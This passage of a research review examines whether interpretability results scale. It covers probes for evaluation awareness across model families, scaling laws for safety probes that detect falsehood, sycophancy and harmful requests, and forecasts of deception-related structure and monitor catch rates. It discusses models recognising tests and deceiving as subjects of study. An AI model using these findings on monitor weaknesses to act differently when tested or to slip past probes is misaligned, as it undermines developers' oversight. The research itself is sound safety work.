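In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) used more sizes per family and included Qwen. Manek also asked each model directly whether each of the 400 prompts came from an evaluation or deployment.

| Model | AUROC at best layer | Relative depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
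| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 52% |

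As model size increases, the AUROC rises, drops and partly recovers in Qwen 2.5, and falls throughout in Gemma 2. The Qwen drop between 3 and 7 billion parameters is about three standard errors, so the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain it. But the six Qwen models are weak evidence against any overall trend. A straight line through them has a slope of −0.008 per tenfold increase in size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.08, which is consistent with a moderate rise.

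Manek puts more weight on depth. In Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the best layer for probing is late in the smaller models and earlier in the larger ones, though the smallest Qwen model doesn't fit the pattern. Manek cautiously suggests that small models detect tests from surface cues, which a probe can read easily only after much processing, while large models represent the context more abstractly from the start.

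The best layer can also move when two layers are nearly tied, and later evidence suggests that it is a fragile measure. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used the same probing method on Qwen3 models, which can run with or without reasoning. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the best layer was 33 of 39 without reasoning and 6 of 39 with it, and the AUROC was about 0.69 in both cases. The weights were identical, so the best layer moved from late to early in the network with no change in model size.

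Manek's behavioural results don't follow the probe results either. The model with the highest AUROC, a Llama model, was no better than chance when asked, and it gave a usable answer to only 60% of the prompts. The two Qwen models with the highest AUROCs also performed at chance. Gemma 2 2B was the most accurate, at 77%. These accuracies may depend on the wording of the question, because Manek tried only one. On a different task, recognising tests from chat transcripts, Nayan and colleagues found that models with up to 2 billion parameters were near chance and Gemma 2 27B was among the best.

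To check for contamination, Manek gave each model the first 60% of each of 50 SAD questions and compared its continuation with the real one. On ROUGE-L, an overlap score from 0 to 1, every model scored between 0.11 and 0.16, with no clear difference between families. SAD prompts were also 1.2 to 6.3 times as hard for the models to predict as similar prompts from another part of the dataset, whereas memorised prompts should be easier. The two sets of prompts partly overlap, and neither check can rule out that a model was trained on a wide range of text about AI testing. Still, the evidence of contamination in Qwen came from mathematics benchmarks, so these checks weaken the case for excluding Qwen.

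### Extrapolating the Gemma 2 line

Manek's three Gemma 2 scores lie almost perfectly on a straight line:

AUROC = 0.802 − 0.150 · log₁₀(billions of parameters).

The line gives 0.757, 0.659 and 0.587 for the three models, within 0.002 of the measurements. For a model with 270 billion parameters, it predicts 0.44.

An AUROC of 0.44 is a weak signal in the opposite direction rather than a sign of very little evaluation awareness. The probe would rank the prompts slightly worse than chance, and reversing its scores would give 0.56. The line passes through 0.5 at about 100 billion parameters. By Chaudhary and colleagues' measure, awareness would fall from 0.26 at 2 billion parameters to zero at 100 billion, then rise to 0.06 at 270 billion and 0.21 at 2.7 trillion.

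Researchers are unlikely to observe the predicted AUROC of 0.44. Manek reports the highest AUROC of any layer, so every layer would have to score below chance. If a model had 40 layers with no signal and independent scores, the highest score would still average about 0.56. The real curve therefore has to flatten, and the 27-billion-parameter model, at 0.586, may already be close to the floor.

The near-perfect fit is also partly luck. Each score has a standard error of about 0.026 from the choice of prompts, and three points with independent errors of that size would lie this close to a line only about 5% of the time. Using that error instead of the tiny residuals, the 95% prediction interval at 270 billion parameters runs from 0.32 to 0.55. Another family gives an equally straight line with the opposite slope. Nayan and colleagues measured 0.680, 0.755 and 0.810 in instruction-tuned Gemma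 3 models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters, a rise of 0.12 per tenfold increase in size. (Instruction tuning is training that teaches a model to follow requests.)

### The six premises

Neither paper shows that the probe detects the same mechanism at every size. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked models to classify prompts and explain their reasoning. In Gemma 3, formatting and artificial-looking content made up 96% of the reasons at 1 billion parameters and 94% at 4 billion, but only 66% at 12 billion. In most of the remaining cases, the largest model inferred the tester's purpose or recalled a known benchmark. Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that a model's explanation may not match its internal computation. If the explanations do match, a single curve across model sizes would combine measurements of format detection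 in small models with measurements of something closer to real recognition in larger ones.

Format can skew a probe's results. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat. When Devbunova rewrote ordinary requests in benchmark format, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. Training on examples that varied format and context separately cut this to 7.2%. The scaling papers are less exposed to this problem because both answers in each of their 203 pairs follow the same question. However, the SAD prompts they score can still differ in format.

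The second premise, that the measure means the same thing at each size, has the most evidence against it. Nayan and colleagues also tested the Gemma 3 models on prompts that vary format and context separately. The AUROCs were 0.745, 0.673 and 0.728, without the steady rise seen on SAD.

The instructions given to the model can also affect how well the probe performs. Chaudhary and colleagues used a system prompt asking the model to guess whether a text came from testing or deployment, both when building the probe and when scoring the SAD prompts. Nguyen and colleagues used it only when building the probe. The blog post *Hidden Evaluation Awareness* reports that adding this prompt when building the probe lowered the AUROC for Gemma 3 1B but raised it substantially for Gemma 3 4B. Including or omitting the prompt could therefore create or remove a rising trend between two model sizes.

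Reversed signals are another problem. Manek builds the probe from answer tokens but scores it on all tokens of a prompt, and warns against interpreting the sign of the result. Manek describes v as the evaluation average minus the deployment average but counts deployment prompts as the positive examples, so an AUROC above 0.5 seems to mean that deployment prompts lie further along the "evaluation" direction. Chaudhary and colleagues avoid the issue of sign by measuring distance from 0.5, but this counts a probe that works backwards as evidence of awareness. In Singh and Chaudhary's data, the strongest signal in Phi-3-Medium is an AUROC of 0.22, which is 0.28 below 0.5. Measured by distance from 0.5, awareness grows from 0.20 in Phi-3-Mini to 0.28 in Phi-3-Medium. If only AUROCs above 0.5 count, it grows from 0.20 to 0.23.

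The layer profiles are also surprisingly jagged. Four consecutive layers of Gemma 3 4B score 0.44, 0.75, 0.44 and 0.72, even though each layer only adds to a running total. The best score could depend heavily on small details of the method.

A low AUROC also doesn't show that the information is missing. Nayan and colleagues found that the probe built from yes-or-no questions scored 0.707 on SAD in Gemma 2 9B. A classifier trained on labelled SAD prompts scored 0.996 on held-out ones. The classifier may use superficial differences between the prompts, and its accuracy depends on how many labels it has. But the gap suggests that the scaling papers measure how well one direction transfers to new prompts, which could change with size even if the model's ability to recognise tests did not.

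The two papers also differ in how well they isolate size. Chaudhary and colleagues combine families with different designs and training, and their largest model comes from a different family than their smallest. Manek compares models within families, which isolates size better but doesn't remove differences in training. Instruction tuning may matter more than size. Gemma 3's scores on SAD rose steadily with size only in the tuned versions. The base versions, which haven't been instruction-tuned, scored 0.761, 0.773 and 0.696. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) likewise found the signal in the base versions of two Olmo 3 models, and found that it was stronger after the first stage of fine-tuning.

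The papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest, because they mostly studied different generations of models. Chaudhary and colleagues used Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, while Manek used Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. Both tested Qwen 2.5, the only family they share, and neither found a steady rise there.

Neither paper has more than one training run per size, so variation between seeds is unknown. Repeated measurements of the same models already disagree:

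| Model (instruction-tuned in later studies) | Manek | Nayan and colleagues | Singh and Chaudhary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.687 | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.707 | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.860 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.696 | – |
| Gemma 3 1B | – | 0.680 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 4B | – | 0.755 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 12B | – | 0.810 | 0.79 |

The Llama results agree closely, and both later studies found a rise in Gemma 3. But Manek found a fall between the two smaller Gemma 2 models, while Nayan and colleagues found a slight rise. Results for the base versions also rose, from 0.675 to 0.755. The best layer of the tuned 9-billion-parameter model was at the end of the network in Manek's measurements but at layer 4 of 41 in Nayan and colleagues'. Nayan and colleagues didn't report a probe result for the 27-billion-parameter model, so the lowest point on Manek's line remains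 unchecked.

An unbroken power law can't be the right curve for the measure Chaudhary and colleagues chose, because distance from 0.5 can never exceed 0.5. Singh and Chaudhary's highest AUROCs for Gemma 3 1B and 12B are 0.11 and 0.29 above chance. A power law through those two scores would reach the maximum of 0.5 at just under 50 billion parameters, well within the range of sizes that Chaudhary and colleagues studied. It would also give 0.19 at 4 billion parameters, where the measured value is 0.25. A curve that levels off would be more plausible, but most of these families have too few sizes to show where. Manek argues against a universal power law but doesn't propose another curve.

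Neither paper tests the sixth premise, that the trend continues past the largest model measured. Manek makes no forecast and calls behaviour above 32 billion parameters an open question. Chaudhary and colleagues report no test of whether their law, fitted only to the smaller models, predicts the result for the 70-billion-parameter one, though they could have run it. Even an accurate forecast of AUROC would predict deception poorly. Heidari and colleagues compared probe scores with how clearly six models said they were being tested, and the correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value.

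The best-supported claim is that the signal exists. Heidari and colleagues found a best-layer AUROC above 0.7 in all six models they tested, which came from four families and had 7 to 49 billion parameters. A control with random directions suggested that the separation was specific to the probe. The results of Chaudhary and colleagues are consistent with this finding, and later measurements support a rise with model size in instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models up to 12 billion parameters on SAD prompts. They did not establish a power law or a basis for forecasts.

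Manek's case against a universal law needed less evidence, because one model family without a rise is enough to refute such a law. The Qwen 2.5 results in both papers make that conclusion fairly convincing for this probe and these prompts. The evidence for the fall in Gemma 2 and the shift towards earlier layers is much weaker.

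## Predicting the internals of a larger model

A trend is more likely to continue if its cause is also present in the larger model. Within a model family, a mechanism that helps a small model predict text, such as copying a repeated name, will probably help a larger one too. This is a decent reason to expect common mechanisms to persist, as induction heads did in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

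*Position* (2025), which argues that leading AI laboratories should have to release small "analog" models, gives two more reasons to expect findings to transfer: representations become more alike as models grow, and capabilities improve smoothly with size. The first reason rests on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which held up only in part after Gröger and colleagues' correction. Two models can also represent inputs similarly while using different circuits. The second reason is about behaviour, which can improve smoothly while heads swap roles, as they did in Pythia-160M. Both reasons suggest some continuity between sizes, but they don't show which measurements will follow their trend.

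### The extrapolator's circle

In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about extrapolation in biology and social science, the philosopher Daniel Steel described a general difficulty with such inferences, which he calls the extrapolator's circle. Extrapolating from rats to humans is useful only when researchers can't run the experiment on humans. But to trust the extrapolation, they need to know that rats and humans are alike in the ways that matter, and learning that seems to require the experiment they can't run.

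One response is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. Trott points out in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that this rule permits extrapolation most freely where researchers know least. Extrapolating a trend from three models has the same problem, because three models give researchers few chances to notice a difference.

Steel's own solution is comparative process tracing, in which researchers compare only the stages of a process where the two populations are likely to differ. Steel's main example is aflatoxins, poisons produced by moulds. They cause cancer in rats, but researchers did not find this effect in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins get cancer more often, but exposing them deliberately to test the cause would be unethical. Researchers therefore compared how the three species process the poison. The first stage was similar in all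 three, but in the second, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. The poison also caused the same characteristic mutation in rats and in human cells in the laboratory. Rats were therefore the better guide to humans, and researchers could establish this without tracing the whole process in a living person.

A similar approach could work for a language model that is too large to analyse head by head. A researcher who knows the IOI circuit in small models could check one or two of its steps in the large one, such as whether the name mover heads still depend on the heads that detect the repeated name. Late steps are the most informative if any earlier difference must show up in them, but this is often not true of language models. For example, the two versions of induction described earlier predict the same token in different ways, so checking only the last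 step would miss the difference.

Process tracing also requires a trained model to examine, so a developer who wants a forecast before training needs a theory of how internals change with size.

### Networks that approach a common limit

One such theory concerns width. A parametrisation is a rule for how the initial weights and the learning rate should change as a network is widened. Under some parametrisations, wider networks change their features less during training. The maximal update parametrisation (μP) avoids this, so even an infinitely wide network would learn features. Networks of increasing width should then approach a common limit, in their internals as well as their outputs.

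*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, 2023) tests whether networks of practical width are close to that limit. The paper compares networks of several widths, all trained under μP, on their losses, their predictions on individual test examples, their internal representations and, for transformers, their attention patterns. On every measure, the differences between successive widths shrank as the networks got wider. On a simple image task, a width of 128 was nearly enough to match the widest networks throughout training. ImageNet, a harder image task, required a width of about 512, and transformers trained on a collection of Wikipedia articles required about 4,000.

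These results partly resolve the circularity. If attention patterns have stopped changing between widths of 2,000 and 4,000, theory gives another reason, besides the trend itself, to expect similar patterns at 8,000.

But the required width increases with task difficulty and training length. Narrow networks matched wide ones early in training and then fell behind. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks did not close the gap, so random differences between seeds don't explain it. The Wikipedia collection has about 100 million tokens, while current language models train on trillions and may need to be far wider than 4,000. Only three of the seven Qwen2.5 models are wider than 4,000. The small models that researchers can afford to study are probably the furthest from the limit.

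Vyas and colleagues also kept the number of attention heads fixed as they widened their transformers. Real model families usually add heads and layers, so we can't use these results to predict how many heads will implement a behaviour in a larger model. The results also don't justify extrapolating a steady trend, because a measurement should level off near the limit. A measurement that keeps falling with size suggests that the models are still far from the limit or that something besides width is changing.

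### The quantization model

A second theory describes what larger models add. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, set out to explain why loss falls smoothly with size while particular abilities can appear suddenly. Their model makes three assumptions:

1. Predicting text requires many separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, and a network has either learned a given quantum or not.
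2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first.
3. The frequency with which text calls on each quantum follows a power law.

If the k-th most useful quantum is needed with probability proportional to k^−(α+1), then a network that has learned the first n quanta has

loss − lowest possible loss ∝ n^(−α).

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, then n is proportional to model size and the loss follows a power law in size with the same exponent.

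Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task that satisfies these assumptions, with 500 subtasks of decreasing frequency. Networks learned each subtask rather suddenly at some size, but the average loss still fell smoothly. In real language models, the loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes, perhaps because they depend on several quanta. Six models in the Pythia family followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083. The seventh and largest deviated from this trend, and Michaud and colleagues left it out of the fit.

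According to the theory, networks learn quanta in a fixed order, so a mechanism that a small model has learned should still exist in a larger one. But a model with ten times as many parameters would have ten times as many quanta, and nine-tenths of them would be missing from the smaller model. Each of these new quanta would be needed only rarely, and the theory doesn't predict what they would do.

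Later work supports parts of this account and disputes others. Michaud and colleagues assumed that subtasks follow a power-law distribution, and *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives such a distribution from a model of the data. The paper also suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel, in which case a mechanism could keep strengthening long after it first appears. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model predicts the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training time.

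The theory has an even larger gap for circuit research because it defines a quantum by its function. Three heads could implement the same quantum in one model and thirty in the next, and both cases would be the same under the theory. It therefore can't predict heads-to-80%, the depth of a circuit or the damage from an ablation.

Neither theory covers everything that developers change when they build a larger model. The width results compare networks of the same depth trained on the same data. The quantization model assumes a fixed distribution of text, so adding more code, for example, could change which quanta a model learns first. Post-training is probably the most serious omission for safety, because it changes what the model learns to do without changing its size.

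### Scaling laws for safety probes

Researchers can fit a curve to results from small models and check it on larger ones, even without a complete theory. The most thorough attempt so far is *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026). Developers use safety probes to monitor a model's activations for signs of trouble, such as a harmful request. Each new model needs a new probe, and Wu and Wei asked whether a developer could predict the probe's performance in advance.

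Existing datasets were too easy or too small to show a trend, so the researchers built six new ones with up to a million labelled examples each. The tasks were to judge whether a statement is true, detect sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), decide whether content breaks a policy, and recognise harmful requests presented alone, inside jailbreaks (text designed to get a model to ignore its safety training), and inside documents that an AI agent reads. The examples came in pairs that differed only in the words that determined the label. For example, one pair contained the true statement "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and a false version that named the Marine Corps instead.

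Wu and Wei probed 20 base models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using between 32 and a million labels. One type of probe read a single layer at the last token. The other, called CC++, read every layer at every token. They measured

probe error = 1 − AUROC,

which is 0 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for guessing. A power law in this error never passes the limit of 0, which avoids one problem with the proposed law for evaluation awareness.

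With a million labels, the error fell as a power law in model size:

E(N) = A·N^(−α),

where N is in billions of parameters. For CC++ on the truth task, the seven Qwen2.5 models gave A = 0.15 and α = 0.22, with a standard error of 0.02 on α. The measured error fell from 0.18 in the smallest model to 0.056 in the largest. The law also described the other families, but the slopes varied:

| Family | Sizes | Error after doubling model size | Error after a tenfold increase |
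|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | × 0.76 | × 0.40 |
| Gemma 4 | 4 | × 0.79 | × 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | × 0.86 | × 0.61 |
| OLMo 3 | 2 | × 0.89 | × 0.68 |
| Ministral 3 | 3 | × 0.93 | × 0.79 |

The evidence for a power law is strongest in Qwen2.5. OLMo 3 provides only two points, and a power law fits any two points exactly, so its results can't show whether the shape is right. But the error fell with size in all 30 combinations of task and family. Across those combinations, the CC++ exponent ranged from 0.04 to 0.63, so a tenfold increase in size would multiply the error by anything from 0.91 to 0.23. Because the exponent varies this much, a developer can't use one measured on another family or task.

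A second law describes how the error depends on D, the number of labels:

error = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B ÷ (B + D·√N).

The error is 0.5 with no labels and approaches E(N) as labels are added, more quickly in larger models. For Qwen2.5 on the truth task, B is 3,400. With 1,000 labels, the formula gives an error of about 0.32 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.18 for the 72-billion one. Larger models can therefore look much more readable in a study with few labels, partly because their probes learn faster.

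This second law is rougher than the first. Its typical error on the 70 Qwen2.5 measurements was 0.030, and the worst was 0.115. The square root is also a compromise between families. When Wu and Wei fitted a separate exponent of N for each family, using CC++ on the truth task, the best fits ranged from 0.11 to 0.64.

### How well the laws forecast

Wu and Wei fitted the size law to the smallest three or more models in a family and predicted the next one. Of 72 forecasts, 72% were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% were within 0.05. A straight line in log size through the last two models was within 0.02 in 54% of cases. On Qwen2.5, the law succeeded in 7 of 12 cases when fitted to three sizes and in 10 of 12 when fitted to six. One would expect more sizes to help, but with so few cases, a difference this large could easily arise by chance.

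The 72% applies only to probes with the maximum number of labels. When Wu and Wei predicted the error at every number of labels, only 47% of forecasts were within 0.02.

The next size is also a short step, usually two to four times as many parameters. By the fitted law, the error on the truth task falls only from 0.070 to 0.058 between the two largest Qwen2.5 models, so predicting no change would also be within 0.02. A fairer test is whether the forecast is within 25% of the measured error. The law still did better on this test, passing in 72% of cases compared with 49% for predicting no change. The 95% interval for the difference is 8 to 39 percentage points.

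A longer test is more impressive. Wu and Wei fitted the law to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and predicted the four larger ones, for 11 combinations of probe and task. The table shows how many forecasts were within 0.02:

| Predicted model | Size relative to the 3B model | Power law | Same error as the 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2.5× | 7 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| 14B | 4.8× | 8 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
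| 32B | 11× | 7 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| 72B | 24× | 8 of 11 | 2 of 11 |

The law was no better than predicting no change for the next model size, but much better for the largest model. This is good evidence that some internal measurements can support forecasts over a tenfold or greater increase in scale. However, the evidence comes from one model family, and all 11 combinations use the same seven models. The tasks also overlap, because the sycophancy data reuse the true and false statements, and the jailbreak and document data reuse the harmful requests.

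The forecasts can also help with practical choices. Wu and Wei compared two ways to reach a target error, collecting more labels or moving to a larger model, and asked which required the smaller product of parameters and labels. The laws predicted this correctly in 33 of 45 cases. The best alternative rule, moving to a larger model once extra labels stop helping, was correct in 26.

### What the probe laws leave out

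Across families and tasks, width predicted the CC++ error about as well as parameter count did, so parameter count may not drive the improvement. The exponent depends on the probe as well as the language model. It was smaller for CC++ than for the last-token probe in 22 of 30 combinations of task and family.

Training also affects the error. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model had an error of 0.151 after the first stage of pre-training and 0.111 at release. That drop of 0.04 is about the same as the difference in error between the released 7- and 32-billion-parameter models. Size is also ambiguous in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. One such Qwen3.5 model had an error of 0.044, while the family's law predicted 0.028 from its total parameter count and 0.089 from the number it uses per token.

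The laws come from base models, but developers usually deploy post-trained ones. When Wu and Wei applied the base-model laws to the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, the forecasts of probe error were too high in all 56 cases, by 0.084 on average, so the probes worked better than expected. Refitting the laws to the tuned models restored their accuracy. In Qwen3.5, however, post-training left probe error slightly above the base-model line, so developers can't assume that post-training always reduces it.

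A power law in a probe's error can also break down because of the quantity the probe is meant to read. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) studied tiny transformers that predict symbols from a process with three hidden states. An ideal predictor would track the probability of each state, so the study used a probe to estimate those probabilities from the activations. The probe's error fell roughly as a power law for about 30 million training steps. In the one run that continued to 100 million, the error then rose and began to level off.

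Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the transformer was approaching a representation of its own, close to the ideal but not identical to it. The transformer was closer to the ideal partway through training than at the end. Nobody has shown the same pattern across model sizes, but probes for truth or harm also compare a model with categories that people chose. Wu and Wei found no sign of a permanent gap in models of up to 72 billion parameters, which is reassuring only for models in that range.

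Information that a probe can read from a model's activations may not affect the model's output. Suppose a truth probe improves from 0.90 to 0.96 AUROC between two models. The larger model might use that information to avoid false statements, to make false statements more convincing, or not at all. We also can't tell from the probe's error which heads carry the information or whether ablating them would change the output. So a scaling law that predicts probe performance well is only weak evidence that circuit strength or localization will follow a scaling law of its own.

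### Forecasts of legibility

Whether larger models are easier or harder to understand may depend on how capable they are. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes a conjecture by Olah, an interpretability researcher, about how this changes as models improve. He expects very simple models, such as linear regression, to be easy to understand, and somewhat more capable ones to be confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. As models approach roughly human-level ability, their concepts should become clearer. Beyond that level, he expects the concepts to stay clear but become alien to people, making the models harder to understand again.

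Hubinger presents this curve as an interpretation of Olah's views, one that Olah might not fully endorse. The curve is a sketch without units or fitted data, and its horizontal axis is capability rather than size. Its main example is InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, which was easier to interpret than the earlier AlexNet. Hubinger also suggests that the final decline might disappear if AI systems helped people interpret the models.

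*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether scale makes individual units easier to understand. Participants saw images that strongly or weakly activated a unit, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine vision models. They were right about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made units easier to understand, and the newest designs did slightly worse than the oldest.

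This result counts against a simple rule that bigger models are more legible, but it barely tests Olah's curve. The models had 6.8 to 89 million parameters and varied in design. The oldest was GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, so the study begins with the model Olah gave as an example of improvement. It includes nothing near human-level general ability.

The test also has a flaw. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated it for two of the nine models with example images that revealed almost nothing about the unit. Participants still chose correctly 60% of the time for one model and 54% for the other, probably by ruling out the wrong image. When scores were measured from these baselines, the order of the two models reversed. The paper's own study of six vision models asked people to point to where a feature appeared in a new image or to describe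 it in words. The clarity of a model's features did not correlate with its performance on other tasks. Four widely used general-purpose models had less clear features than an ordinary image classifier of the same size.

Other evidence is more favourable to Olah's view. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) used automated measures and found that among convolutional networks, the family that includes InceptionV1, smaller and less accurate models were usually less interpretable. Vision transformers also tended to score low on interpretability, so design seems to matter as well as capability.

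A single curve may not describe how a model's internals change with scale. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond to the same inputs in independently trained models. They ran pairs of language models, such as Pythia and OPT, on the same 10 million tokens and kept the pairs of neurons that were each other's closest match. In models with up to 30 billion parameters, the number of these shared neurons grew as a power law in the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons would therefore have three to five times as many shared ones, but the fraction of its neurons that are shared would fall by half or more.

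The shared neurons became more selective as models grew, while the rest continued to respond to mixtures of unrelated things. One shared neuron in Pythia-6.9B could pick out JavaScript almost perfectly from a collection of code in several languages. Dravid and colleagues explain the trend as competition for limited space, in which the most useful features get their own neurons and the growing number of less useful ones are represented several to a neuron. Part of the difference comes from how the shared neurons were chosen, since a neuron that responds to one clear feature is easier to match across models, but this alone doesn't explain why the difference grows with model size.

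This result shows how legibility can rise by one measure and fall by another. In a larger model, a researcher who looks for the clearest neurons would find more of them, and they would be clearer, but one who samples neurons at random, as Zimmermann and colleagues did with units, would find that a smaller fraction are clear. Neither researcher could predict from these results whether the neurons involved in deception are among the clear ones.

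A larger model's interpretability may be easier to forecast when developers design for it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes models with a built-in module of human-understandable concepts. All four of its interpretability measures improved with training compute. Its extrapolation to an 8-billion-parameter model predicted the loss to within 0.11. For the interpretability measures, the paper reports only that the extrapolations stayed within the range of possible values, which is a much weaker test.

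### What a developer could forecast about deception

Suppose a developer has models with 1, 3, 10 and 30 billion parameters and plans to train one with 100 billion. The developer wants to know whether the new model will have internal structure related to deception or goals. For example, it might represent a statement as false while asserting it, or represent an aim that it is pursuing across many tasks.

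Forecasts are best supported for concepts that people can label. If a truth probe has improved steadily across the four models, it will probably work at least as well on the fifth, provided the design and training stay similar. The developer can estimate the probe's error and how many labels it will need, and should give a range with the estimate. For a hypothetical Qwen2.5 model ten times larger than the largest real one, extrapolating the power law gives an error of about 0.035 on the truth task, with a 95% prediction interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.05 if the law continues to hold.

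Even with an error that low, a monitor could miss many cases of deception. Deception may be rare, so a useful monitor must raise very few false alarms. If probe scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a probe with an error of 0.035 catches about 59% of deceptive cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and only 30% at a rate of 0.1%.

Wu and Wei's probes also show how well a model represents falsehood or sycophancy in a text, not whether the model itself is being deceptive. In their truth task, the model reads statements that other people wrote. In their sycophancy task, the researchers wrote the assistant's reply, so the model never chooses whether to flatter the user. To detect deception, the developer would need examples in which the model itself chose to deceive, and small models may provide few realistic ones.

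Forecasting whether deceptive or goal-directed structure will appear is much harder. If none of the four smaller models has it, every measurement is zero and there is no trend to extend. Under the quantization model, larger models have many mechanisms that smaller ones lack, so the structure could still appear in the larger model. If the smaller models do have such structure, the developer has good reason to look for it in the new one, but little basis for predicting its strength or location. Post-training could also create, strengthen or hide it after the pre-training measurements are complete.

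To answer these questions, the developer has to measure the new model directly, both before and after post-training. The probe has to be retrained on the new model and tested on kinds of text it was not trained on. To find out whether the model uses the information the probe reads, the developer could remove or alter it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Training a copy of the model to deceive would show whether the monitor can catch a known case, although deception that arose naturally might look different inside the model.

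Some of this work can start before training ends. Checkpoints of the large model are much closer to the finished model than any smaller model, so they provide the partial information about the target that Steel's approach needs. In Wu and Wei's data, the probe error of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model had already fallen to 0.286 after 10,000 training steps. The developer could compare each checkpoint of the new model with checkpoints of the smaller models at similar points in training.

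The developer should also record the forecast before measuring. If the new model's probe error is well outside the predicted range, in either direction, something about the model or the measurement has probably changed, and the developer should find out what before relying on any other conclusion from the smaller models.
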